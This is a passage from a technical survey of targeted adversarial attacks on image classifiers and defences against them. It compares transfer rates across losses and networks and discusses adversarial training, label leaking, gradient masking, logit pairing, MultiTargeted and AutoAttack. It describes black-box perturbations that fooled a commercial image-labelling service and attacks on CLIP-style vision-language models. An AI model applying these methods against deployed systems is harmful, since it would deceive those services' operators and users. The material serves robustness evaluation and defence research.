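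Most of this gap comes from training one generator per target class instead of optimising each image separately. Two earlier generators trained this way, using versions of the cross-entropy loss on class scores rather than features, had already reached 71.7% and 73.6% on the same pair of networks. The newer, feature-based objective made a larger difference with VGG19 as the surrogate, where the rate on DenseNet-121 rose from about 16% to 45.8%. The paper's most prominent result also uses this surrogate. It is a rate of 32.6% on a wide ResNet, four times that of the best earlier generator. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the rate on the same wide ResNet rose only from 69.3% to 78.3%.

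The discriminator behind all these figures was a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, so the attack was output-level. A generator also transferred better than the two earlier ones when its discriminator was trained on unlabelled images, and this result is better evidence for a feature-level objective.

### Raising one logit for longer

Zhao and colleagues replied that earlier researchers had stopped their output-level attacks too soon. Most had used 20 steps or fewer, enough for an untargeted attack to reach its full transfer rate but not for a targeted one. Zhao's team ran attacks for 300 steps with a budget of 16 on 1,000 images from a 2017 attack competition, and combined random resizing, gradient smoothing and momentum. The table compares cross-entropy with the logit loss, which only raises the target's logit.

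| Surrogate and second network | Cross-entropy, 20 steps | Cross-entropy, 300 steps | Logit loss, 20 steps | Logit loss, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 42.6% | 29.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 17.3% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 2.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 13.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 43.7% |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 13.2% |
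| Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | 0.8% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 5.3% |

After 20 steps, the two losses usually perform about equally well. The logit loss gains far more from the remaining steps, which fits the argument that its push toward the target never weakens. Weng and colleagues repeated the logit attack five times, and their average rates after 300 steps were within 2.5 percentage points of these for every pair of networks.

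The choice of network matters at least as much as the loss. Inception-v3 was hard to fool with perturbations from any surrogate, and perturbations computed on it or on VGG-16 transferred poorly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the shortcut connections between layers in ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 make them better surrogates.

The logit loss transferred better than the triplet loss of Li and colleagues, even though only the triplet loss pushes the source class down. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the triplet attack reached its target on DenseNet-121 for 54.7% of images after 300 steps, compared with 72.5% for the logit loss. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the triplet attack did even worse than cross-entropy. Pushing the source class down is therefore not enough to make an attack transfer. However, Zhao and colleagues attribute the triplet attack's poor results to its gradient, which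 grows as the attack proceeds.

They then compared the logit attack with Naseer and colleagues' generator on the same ten target classes. "Ensemble" means that they used four ResNets of different sizes together as surrogates.

| Budget | Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | Ensemble to DenseNet-121 | Ensemble to VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Generator | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
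| 16 | Logit loss | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | Generator | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit loss | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

The generator performs better with a single surrogate at the larger budget, but the logit attack performs clearly better with the ensemble and equally well or better at the smaller budget. A generator learns patterns typical of the target class, and these may need a budget larger than 8 to appear clearly. The logit attack took about three seconds per image and, unlike the generator, needs no training.

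The comparison with the multi-layer Feature Distribution Attack is less informative. Its developers hadn't released their code, so Zhao and colleagues could only repeat an experiment that starts from random noise and sets no limit on the perturbation. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the second network, the Feature Distribution Attack reached the target class for 65.8% of images, cross-entropy for 69.3% and the logit loss for 84.1%. These images contain no original object, so the experiment can't show which attack is better at hiding the object in a real photo.

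Another experiment suggests that a perturbation doesn't have to be designed to remove a particular object. For each target class, Zhao and colleagues computed one perturbation on a plain grey image and added it to all 1,000 photographs. With the logit loss and a budget of 16, it produced the target label for 65.9% of photographs on VGG-16, 22.8% on ResNet-50 and 4.7% on Inception-v3. They computed each perturbation on the same network they tested it on, so these aren't transfer rates between models. The perturbation can only have worked by adding enough of the target's pattern to outweigh what the photograph showed.

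### Results by target rank

Zhao and colleagues also varied the target class's rank on the unaltered image, from 2nd (the most confusing class) to 1,000th (the least likely). The table shows the targeted success rate on another network.

| Rank of the target | Cross-entropy | Triplet attack | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
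| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

The rates for cross-entropy are far higher than with any single surrogate in the earlier table, so these images probably came from an ensemble, but the comparison between losses still holds. Cross-entropy does best on the most confusing class, but the logit loss does more than twice as well as cross-entropy on the least likely class, so testing only the most confusing class would be misleading.

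Gao and colleagues found that the success rate of a feature-level attack fell from 38% for the most confusing class to less than 2% for the least likely one. With the logit loss, the success rate falls by little more than a third. The least likely class is still the hardest target in the table, but the very poor transfer seen in 2016 came largely from the attacks used then.

### Combining scores and features

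Later papers often start with an attack on the model's outputs and add a step that uses hidden features. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) first computes an ordinary targeted perturbation, then adjusts it using the surrogate's hidden features and averages the perturbations along the way. The table compares its cross-entropy results with Zhao and colleagues' results for the logit loss alone. Both used targets that were either random or fixed without regard to rank, but the runs were separate, so small differences mean little.

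| Surrogate and second network | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with feature adjustment | Logit loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 44.9% | 66.3% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | 30.5% | 60.2% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 3.9% | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 19.0% | 50.7% | 43.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 11.3% | 50.3% | 38.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to Inception-v3 | 2.3% | 16.2% | 7.6% |

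Adjusting the features improves the cross-entropy attack about as much as switching to the logit loss does, and more when DenseNet-121 is the surrogate. The two improvements partly add up. Feature adjustment raised the logit attack's success rate by about ten points in transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and almost doubled it in transfer to Inception-v3.

Other combinations help less. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) makes the features of the whole image similar to those of a small part of it, so that the perturbation works at both scales. This added little when combined with the logit loss. According to the paper, this is because the target's logit can rise without limit while the similarity can't exceed 1, so the attack mainly raises the logit instead of making the features more similar.

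### A commercial image-recognition service

Google Cloud Vision labels images without revealing its model, and its labels don't match the ImageNet classes. In the tests below, an attack counted as a success if the service's labels, up to ten per image, included the target or a label with a similar meaning.

Zhao and colleagues computed perturbations jointly on four different networks and submitted 100 images for each loss to an image-labelling service. The service returned the target label for 18 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy. With each loss, it still returned the correct label for 49 of the 100 images. It returns only labels with a confidence of at least 50%, so it often still clearly recognised the original object.

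*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) reports much higher rates using only ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Its baseline attack succeeded on 232 of 500 images, and its new method on 342. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022) tested five target classes, also with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Depending on the class, the generator of Naseer and colleagues succeeded on 0% to 26% of images, and the paper's own generator, M3D, on 23% to 61%. M3D trains against two discriminators so that it relies less on the quirks of either.

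These rates can't be ranked because each paper used its own images and its own judgment of which labels were similar enough to the target to count. The 61%, for example, is for the target "bulldog", and the label "dog" also counted as a success. For "parachute", which had no substitute label, M3D reached 23%. Still, perturbations within a budget of 16 have repeatedly made a service return the target label or a similar one, even though the attackers had never seen its model and used no queries to guide them.

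### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran their targeted attacks on 1,000 images with a budget of 16 and, for iterative attacks, 300 steps. They name ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate. Their published averages include the surrogate and five defences, so the last column below averages their figures over only the seven other undefended networks. Four of those seven are vision transformers or resemble them.

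| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | Mean success on seven other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet attack | 100.0% | 6.4% |
| Feature fine-tuning | 97.3% | 9.2% |
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 14.6% |
| Generator of Naseer and colleagues | 71.1% | 36.6% |
| Clean feature mixup | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| *Everywhere Attack* | 99.8% | 54.0% |
| M3D generator | 88.5% | 61.9% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 77.6% |

Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that manipulating intermediate features consistently beats manipulating the logits. One of the three attacks they cite as evidence is the triplet attack, whose loss depends on the logits. Another, feature fine-tuning, strengthens features of the target and suppresses those of the original class in a middle layer, but it does worse than the logit loss on the seven other networks.

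Only clean feature mixup supports their conclusion. During the attack, it randomly mixes the altered image's hidden features with those of unrelated, unaltered images. This makes it harder for the perturbation to depend on exact activations in the surrogate, but it doesn't specify what the features should become. Its success is therefore better evidence that overfitting limits transfer than that the attacker should aim at the target class's features.

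The benchmark may also understate how well the logit attack works. With 300 steps, an output-level attack should reach nearly every target on a network the attacker can inspect, but this one reached only 57.2%. Its rate on VGG-16 was 22.8%, compared with 62.7% in the original paper. Part of the difference may be explained by the newer version of ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues recommend, which was trained with more heavily altered images.

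Two of the three highest rates in the table come from attacks that vary the surrogate's input. L2T, designed for untargeted attacks, transforms the image before computing the gradient. *Everywhere Attack* optimizes many regions of the image toward the target class at once, so that a network relying on a different region from the surrogate still detects the target. Both can use an output-level loss. Wang and colleagues caution against ranking attacks of different types, because an attacker can combine them and some need much more computation.

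Targeted perturbations computed on convolutional networks are still harder to transfer to vision transformers. In the *Everywhere Attack* tests, the logit attack made three transformers predict a random target class for an average of 0.6% to 10.2% of images, depending on the surrogate. Adding the regional targets raised this to between 1.0% and 18.3%.

The benchmark supports feature-level objectives more strongly for untargeted attacks. A generator trained to make hidden features as different as possible from the original ones fooled the same seven networks on 87.5% of images on average, compared with 76.7% for one trained on class scores. The difference was largest on the transformers. The two generators may have had different surrogates, so the comparison isn't strict.

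### New pictures of the same object

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, argue that small changes to a single photograph are increasingly unreliable, particularly when the attack must transfer. They instead generate a new picture of the same object, such as a particular corgi in another pose or setting, that the classifier assigns to the target class. They describe the search as drawing an image $x$ from

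$$p_{adv}(x) \propto p_{vic}(x) \, p_{dis}(x)$$

where $p_{vic}$ is high for images that the classifier assigns to the target, and $p_{dis}$ is high for images that count as close to the original. An ordinary attack centres $p_{dis}$ on one photograph. Zhang and colleagues spread it over many pictures of the corgi, which they generate with a model fine-tuned on a handful of photographs.

They prove that spreading it out brings the two distributions closer. Let $p_{dis}(x) \propto e^{-\beta D(x, \mu)}$, where $D$ is the distance from a centre $\mu$ and a smaller $\beta$ means a wider spread. Differentiating the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

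$$\frac{d}{d\beta} D_{KL}(p_{vic} \| p_{dis}) = E_{vic}[D] - E_{dis}[D]$$

where $E$ is the average distance from the centre under each distribution. This is positive as long as images of the target class lie farther from the corgi than typical pictures of the corgi do, so lowering $\beta$ reduces the divergence.

Zhang and colleagues report higher targeted success rates as a result. But the theorem concerns a classifier that the attacker can inspect, and closer distributions don't guarantee that a picture will fool a different classifier. The team also generates several pictures and keeps the one for which the target ranks highest, which raises the success rate by itself. Since the attacker replaces the whole picture, the result is weak evidence about whether a faint perturbation can hide the original object.

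### Targets without a list of classes

A vision-language model can compare an image with any piece of text, so it has no fixed list from which to take a least likely or most confusing class. CLIP, for example, turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, and its training makes the embeddings of matching pairs similar. The attacker can choose a target text or picture with embedding $e_t$ and change the image $x'$ to maximise

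$$\frac{E(x')^\top e_t}{\|E(x')\| \, \|e_t\|}$$

where $E(x')$ is the image's embedding. If someone uses CLIP as a classifier by supplying a list of class names, the usual targets exist again, but they depend on that list.

Targeted perturbations computed on an image classifier can also work on models with a different architecture or training objective. In 2021, researchers computed targeted images on convolutional networks trained to resist very small perturbations. These images transferred much better than those computed on ordinary networks, and some also worked on vision transformers and on CLIP, which was trained with a different objective.

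According to Wang and colleagues, the shared space of image and text embeddings helps attacks transfer between vision-language models. Attacks that ignore how a model combines images with text often transfer poorly. VLATTACK, one method they review, therefore searches for changes to the image and the text together. The altered image-text pairs also fooled models that VLATTACK hadn't used to compute them.

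## Are these attacks good for training and testing defences?

In adversarial training, developers attack images while the network is still learning and train it to give those images their correct labels. They recompute the attack as the weights change, so the procedure has the form

$$\min_\theta \; E_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} J(x + \delta, y; \theta) \right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $S$ for the perturbations within the budget and $E$ for the average over the training images. The inner part is an untargeted attack, which looks for the perturbation that makes the loss on the correct label as large as possible. Developers can replace it with a targeted attack.

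Each attack step needs another pass forwards and backwards through the network, so training on a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training. A one-step attack is much faster. Kurakin and colleagues recommended aiming it at the least likely class or a random class, because they found a flaw in the untargeted version.

### When the perturbation reveals the label

They trained Inception-v3 on ImageNet in batches of 32 images, half of them attacked. Each attacked image had a lower weight than a clean one, so the attacked images made up about 23% of the total weight. The budget varied at random between 0 and 16, because networks trained with a single budget resisted only attacks with that budget. The table shows the accuracy of two networks, each tested with the attack used in its training.

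| Attack in training and testing | Unaltered images | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, untargeted | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step, least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The network trained on the untargeted attack did better on attacked images than on unaltered ones, even though attacks are meant to reduce accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. The untargeted attack computes its gradient from the correct label, so the perturbation depends on that label in a simple and predictable way. A network trained on many such images can learn to identify a husky by the pattern that the attack adds to images of huskies.

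"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" counts a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image when the attack doesn't use that label. The paper re-examined an adversarially trained digit classifier from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed the leaks because the attack caused far more errors than they prevented.

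The least-likely-class attack computes its gradient from the network's prediction and never uses the true label. In the table, the network's accuracy under this attack at a budget of 16 is about 5 points lower than on unaltered images, which is at least plausible for an attack. Label leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations vary more.

Adversarial training doesn't have to target the least likely class. One comparison of training methods tested networks with the one-step untargeted attack at a budget of 16. Training on random targets gave an accuracy of 72.5%, and training on the least likely class gave 72.2%. Leaving the true label out of the training attack isn't enough, however. Training on an untargeted attack that used the predicted label instead gave only 40.0%, hardly better than the 36.7% of a network without adversarial training.

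### One step against many

The next table compares an ordinary Inception-v3 with one trained on the one-step least-likely-class attack. The budget is 16.

| Attack in testing | Ordinary training | Trained on one-step least likely class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One-step, least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterative, untargeted | 25.9% | 23.2% |

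Adversarial training almost eliminated the effect of the one-step attack but gave practically no protection against the iterative version with the same target and budget. It even made the network slightly more vulnerable to the iterative untargeted attack. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, but this did not improve robustness and lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

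Gradient masking probably explains the gap. A network has masked gradients if they vanish or point in unhelpful directions even though successful perturbations exist within the budget. Suppose raising a pixel value by 1 unit slightly lowers the loss on "husky", but raising it by 8 units increases the loss enough to change the label. The gradient reflects only the effect of very small changes, so a one-step attacker lowers the value instead and fails. The very confident network from the second section is another example, because its gradient entries rounded to zero.

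Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found evidence of this on CIFAR-10. They trained one network on one-step attacks and tested it on perturbations with a budget of 16, computed on other networks.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Also trained on one-step attacks | 82.7% | 28.5% |

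The figures are the first network's accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. One-step perturbations from a defended network were weaker than those from an ordinary one, and Na and colleagues suggest that the training turns the gradient towards less harmful images. But iterative perturbations were much stronger when they came from a defended network. The two defended networks therefore shared weaknesses that a single step along the gradient didn't reach.

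### Bilateral Adversarial Training

Wang and Zhang tried to avoid these problems while keeping computation low, as in one-step training. They started from the multi-step adversarial training of Madry and others, which was then the most reliable defence. They found that training with two large attack steps gave nearly the same robustness as training with seven small ones. Against a 100-step attack, the two networks had accuracies of 46.2% and 47.2%. They also found that the squared length of the loss gradient on CIFAR-10 test images averaged 395 for an ordinary network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one.

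From this they inferred that small gradients may be what makes a network robust. If $\epsilon_x$ is the pixel budget and $\epsilon_y$ a similar budget for changing the label, a linear approximation gives

$$J(x', y') \lesssim J(x, y) + \epsilon_x \|\nabla_x J\|_1 + \epsilon_y \|\nabla_y J\|_1$$

Training on altered images and altered labels should therefore shrink both gradients. They call the method Bilateral Adversarial Training because it changes both.

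For the images, they replaced the least likely class with the most confusing one, because one-step attacks aimed at a remote class produce weak training examples. They also started each attack from a random point within the budget. The table compares six CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 8. Both tests use untargeted attacks.

| Attack in training | Random start | Unaltered images | One-step test | Seven-step test |
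|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

Training on attacks that target the least likely class, without a random start, led to severe label leaking on CIFAR-10, unlike in the ImageNet experiment. The attack doesn't use the true label, but it lowers the logit of the class that the network predicts. Its perturbations may therefore share some patterns with those of an untargeted attack, and these patterns may be easier to learn with only ten classes.

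With a random start, the most confusing class was a better training target than the least likely one, by 12.7 points in the seven-step test. But it was hardly better than an untargeted attack (46.8% against 46.4%). The random start mattered as much as the choice of target in these results.

The method's other part changes the label. An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Wang and Zhang take an amount $\epsilon_y$ away from the correct class $c$ and divide it among the wrong classes:

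$$y'_k = \epsilon_y \, \frac{v_k - v_{MC} + \gamma}{\sum_{j \neq c}(v_j - v_{MC} + \gamma)}, \qquad v_k = -\log p_k$$

Here $v_{MC}$ is the value for the most confusing class and $\gamma$ is a small constant such as 0.01. They choose $\epsilon_y$ so that the correct class stays at least β times as probable as any wrong class. The next table applies the formula to the clearer husky photograph from the second section, with β = 9, the value they used on CIFAR-10.

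| Class | Predicted probability | Ordinary label | Perturbed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.727 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Malamute | 0.268 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Tabby cat | 0.005 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Airliner | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.095 |

The least likely class gets the largest share because this raises the loss most, here from 0.32 to 1.41. The method therefore pushes the image towards malamute and the label towards airliner. Training on such labels encourages the network to keep its logits closer together, since giving airliner almost no probability now greatly increases the loss.

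Changing the label had a larger effect than changing the target. In a 20-step test, the new label raised accuracy from 43.4% to 55.3%. Label smoothing, a common technique that divides the weight taken from the correct class equally among the wrong classes, gave 53.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the formula.

The best network, trained for longer and with a budget of 4, had 63.7% accuracy against a 100-step attack with a budget of 8, compared with 47.2% for the network trained by Madry's method. Wang and Zhang also ran a 1,000-step attack with a margin loss, which reduced accuracy to 59.3%. Black-box attacks were weak against their networks, and they took this as a sign that the gradients weren't masked.

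Later tests contradicted these claims. In 2020, Croce and Hein attacked two of the networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and accuracy fell from the published 58.6% and 66.9% to 29.4% and 26.9%, respectively. The 66.9% figure appears to come from a 20-step test of the best network, so the 59.3% from the paper's own strongest test is a fairer comparison, but 26.9% is still less than half of that. A network trained by Madry and others scored 44.0% in the same tests, higher than both, which reversed the earlier ranking.

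This may be partly because the method is meant to produce small gradients, which make gradient-based attacks difficult whether or not the network is robust. The method can therefore succeed through gradient masking.

### What a remote target leaves untested

A network is robust on an image only if no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. For an ImageNet network, the correct class must score higher than all 999 others. An attack on the least likely class looks for a perturbation that makes one particular class score highest. It may cause a different mistake along the way, but its failure is only weak evidence about the other 998 classes. The network's accuracy under this attack is therefore only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, and it can be far above the true value when the target class is very unlikely.

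For example, Na and colleagues trained a digit network on the one-step least-likely-class attack. It kept 89.0% accuracy under the iterative least-likely-class attack, but only 60.2% under the iterative untargeted attack with the same budget.

A better-known case is adversarial logit pairing, a defence that Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. It adds a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the logits of an image $x$ and those of its attacked copy $x'$:

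$$\lambda \, \|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2$$

Suppose an attack on the husky photograph changes the logits from (6, 5, 1, −3) to (4, 4, 1, 5). The squared distance between them is 4 + 1 + 0 + 64 = 69, of which 64 comes from the airliner logit. The network can lower the penalty by keeping that logit low on attacked images. Kannan and colleagues hoped this would also improve the network's internal representations.

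"Adversarial Logit Pairing" used only targeted attacks to train and test Inception-v3 on ImageNet. It followed other researchers' advice to avoid untargeted attacks on ImageNet because they may cause only trivial mistakes. The eight test attacks targeted either a random class or the least likely class, with a perturbation budget of up to 16 and at most 10 steps. The network's accuracy in the worst of these tests was 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for multi-step adversarial training without the logit-pairing penalty and 1.5% for the earlier one-step training.

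Choosing a target class very different from the true one rules out trivial mistakes, which helps when measuring how much damage an attack can do. But that is a poor reason to choose such a target when testing a defence, because a network that resists attempts to make it label a husky "airliner" may still confuse huskies with malamutes.

Ganeshan and colleagues attacked a network trained with logit pairing and two others trained with one-step adversarial training. The table shows the fooling rates.

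| Network and budget | Untargeted, cross-entropy | Untargeted, margin loss | Least likely class | Feature Disruptive Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, budget 8 | 85.0% | 87.2% | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Logit pairing, budget 16 | 97.0% | 98.3% | 64.6% | 94.3% |
| Inception-v3, one-step training, budget 8 | 97.9% | 97.7% | 80.6% | 99.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, one-step training, budget 8 | 91.3% | 89.7% | 61.7% | 99.7% |

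The attacks took 5 steps at a budget of 8 and 10 steps at a budget of 16. Testing only the least likely class at a budget of 8 would overstate the robustness of the logit-pairing network, because nearly half of its predictions survived that attack but only 13% survived the attack using the margin loss.

The results also only partly support Ganeshan and colleagues' statement that their Feature Disruptive Attack consistently outperforms the others, even against defences. It had the highest fooling rate on the two networks with one-step training, but both untargeted attacks had higher rates on the logit-pairing network. At a budget of 16, the untargeted cross-entropy attack also pushed the source class further down that network's ranking, to 302nd place on average compared with 241st for the Feature Disruptive Attack. However, the Feature Disruptive Attack's new labels had originally ranked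 much lower, at 260th on average compared with 42nd.

Against some defences, the least-likely-class attack is stronger than the margin-loss attack. Ganeshan and colleagues also tested eight defences that process the image before classifying it, for example by blurring or compressing it, and the margin-loss attack did worst against all eight. With JPEG compression, its fooling rate was 31.8%, compared with 66.7% for the least likely class, 79.8% for untargeted cross-entropy and 96.2% for the Feature Disruptive Attack. The margin-loss attack stops getting stronger once it has crossed the class boundary, so a small change to the image can undo it.

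### Why more steps broke the defence

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) showed in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that the defence failed even against the kind of attack used in its original evaluation. Using the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released, they lowered accuracy considerably just by raising the number of steps from 20 to 100. They then wrote their own version and ran it for up to 1,000 steps or until it stopped improving, with random targets and a budget of 16.

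The targeted attack reached its target for 98.6% of images and left 0.6% correctly classified, compared with 0.1% for an untargeted attack. Plots around individual images showed that logit pairing sometimes made the loss surface bumpier and lower close to the original image. Attacks needed more steps to get past these bumps, but they still succeeded. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) states a similar conclusion in its title.

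Engstrom and colleagues attacked the published residual networks, but Kannan and colleagues told them that the original results came from different, unreleased models, so this test doesn't directly refute the 27.9% figure. The published networks did use the same defence, though, and were no more robust than ordinary ones at this budget.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticise how logit pairing trains the network. The method includes unaltered images in the training loss, and its attacks lower the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Neither choice matches the min-max objective at the start of this section, so the network never trains on the worst perturbation that the attack could find.

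The number of steps and the choice of target can each make a network look robust. Wang and Zhang's ImageNet results show both effects. They compared their ResNet-152 with an earlier one trained on random targets with about ten times the computing resources. The table gives each network's accuracy with a budget of 16.

| Attack | Bilateral Adversarial Training | Earlier network |
|---|---|---|
| Random target, 10 steps | 46.5% | 52.5% |
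| Random target, 100 steps | 26.6% | 41.7% |
| Untargeted, 10 steps | 19.8% | 17.1% |
| Untargeted, 100 steps | 7.4% | 7.3% |

The earlier network seems far more robust against 100-step attacks with random targets, but the difference disappears with untargeted attacks of the same length. Training on random targets may have helped mainly against attacks that also use random targets.

### Trying one class after another

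Targeted losses become useful for testing when the attacker aims at many classes in turn and counts any mistake as a success. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) introduced such a test in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* and called it MultiTargeted. It works as follows:

1. List every wrong class, or only those with the highest logits if there are too many.
2. Take a class $t$ from the list and start from a random point within the budget.
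3. Change the image in small steps to increase $z_t - z_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and keep it within the budget after each step.
4. Repeat with the next class, and count the network as fooled if any image along the way gets any wrong label.

An untargeted attack with the margin loss increases $\max_{t \neq y} z_t - z_y$ instead. At each step it moves towards the wrong class that currently has the highest logit, which can lead it away from a class it could have reached.

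Suppose an attacker can change a husky photograph only by an amount $\delta$ between −8 and 8. The malamute logit minus the husky logit is $-1 + 0.1\delta$, and the cat logit minus the husky logit is $-1.5 - 0.25\delta$. The malamute logit is always below the husky logit, by 0.2 even at $\delta = 8$, but the cat logit is 0.5 above it at $\delta = -8$. On the unaltered image, the malamute logit is higher than the cat logit, so an attack using the margin loss pushes $\delta$ up to 8 and fails. It succeeds only if it starts below about −1.4, which happens for 41% of random starts. With two random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. An attacker who targets each class once always succeeds.

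The general reason is that the order of two maximisations doesn't matter:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \max_{t \neq y} \, (z_t - z_y) = \max_{t \neq y} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \, (z_t - z_y)$$

If the network is linear within the budget, $z_t - z_y$ is a linear function of $\delta$ for each wrong class $t$. A linear function has no false peaks on a convex set such as the allowed perturbations, so one run is enough to find its maximum. Gowal and colleagues use this to prove that one run per wrong class always finds the best attack on a locally linear network. The largest of several linear functions can have false peaks, like the one at $\delta = 8$ in the example, so a single run that maximises the largest difference can miss the best attack.

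They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an attack was possible, two runs with the margin loss found it 96.2% of the time. This fell to 92.4% when an attack could reach only one of the two wrong classes. A good defence leaves few classes within reach, so random restarts are least reliable on well-defended networks, where careful testing is most needed.

Adversarially trained networks often behave almost linearly near an image. On two well-known CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted was slightly stronger than an ordinary attack with the same number of gradient steps. It lowered accuracy to 44.05% rather than 44.51% on one network, and to 53.07% rather than 53.70% on the other. On a handwritten-digit network, the ordinary attack was slightly stronger, lowering accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that this network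 was less linear, so extra random starts helped more than extra targets.

On ImageNet, targeting just two of the 999 wrong classes, those with the highest logits, was already more effective than the ordinary attack on all three networks tested, again with equal computation. One network, which had extra blocks for removing noise from its hidden features, looked more robust than the standard version under the ordinary attack, but MultiTargeted reduced both to about the same accuracy. Their developers had trained both on attacks aimed at random classes.

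### The targeted parts of AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defence without adjusting any settings. It combines four attacks:

1. An untargeted gradient attack with cross-entropy, run for 100 steps.
2. The same kind of gradient attack with a targeted loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, for 100 steps each.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary between the correct class and a target, also with nine targets and 100 steps each.
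4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

The network counts as correct on an image only if all four attacks fail. On CIFAR-10, the nine targets cover every wrong class, including the least likely one. On ImageNet, they cover only the nearest nine of the 999 wrong classes, so the test leaves out the remote classes that logit pairing had relied on.

The gradient attacks adjust their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the budget, clipped to the permitted range, to explore widely. With 100 steps, they check their progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the objective, they halve the step size and return to the best image so far. They do the same if the best value hasn't improved since the last check and the step size was left unchanged at that check. This reduces the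 risk that a poorly chosen step size makes a network look robust.

The targeted loss is the scale-independent loss from the second section. FAB uses targets because its untargeted version computes the gradient of every logit at each step, which takes too much time and memory with 1,000 classes. With a target, FAB needs only the boundary between two classes.

Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted versions of a gradient attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks. The targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 cases. Using it instead of the untargeted version lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 27.7% on one ImageNet network with a budget of 4, and from 48.4% to 35.9% on one CIFAR-10 network. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted version, which had nine runs to the untargeted version's five. On handwritten digits, the untargeted version was stronger for six of nine networks,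 the targeted version was stronger for two, and they tied on one, which broadly matches Gowal and colleagues' result.

The next table shows how the separate attacks affected the two networks from Bilateral Adversarial Training. It also includes the untargeted version of the scale-independent loss, which isn't part of AutoAttack for ordinary networks.

| Test | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
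| Accuracy under attack as published | 58.6% | 66.9% |
| Untargeted gradient attack, cross-entropy | 59.1% | 69.6% |
| Square Attack | 64.2% | 66.8% |
| Untargeted gradient attack, scale-independent loss | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Targeted gradient attack, scale-independent loss | 33.6% | 29.7% |
| FAB, targeted | 31.2% | 29.1% |
| All four parts of AutoAttack | 29.4% | 26.9% |

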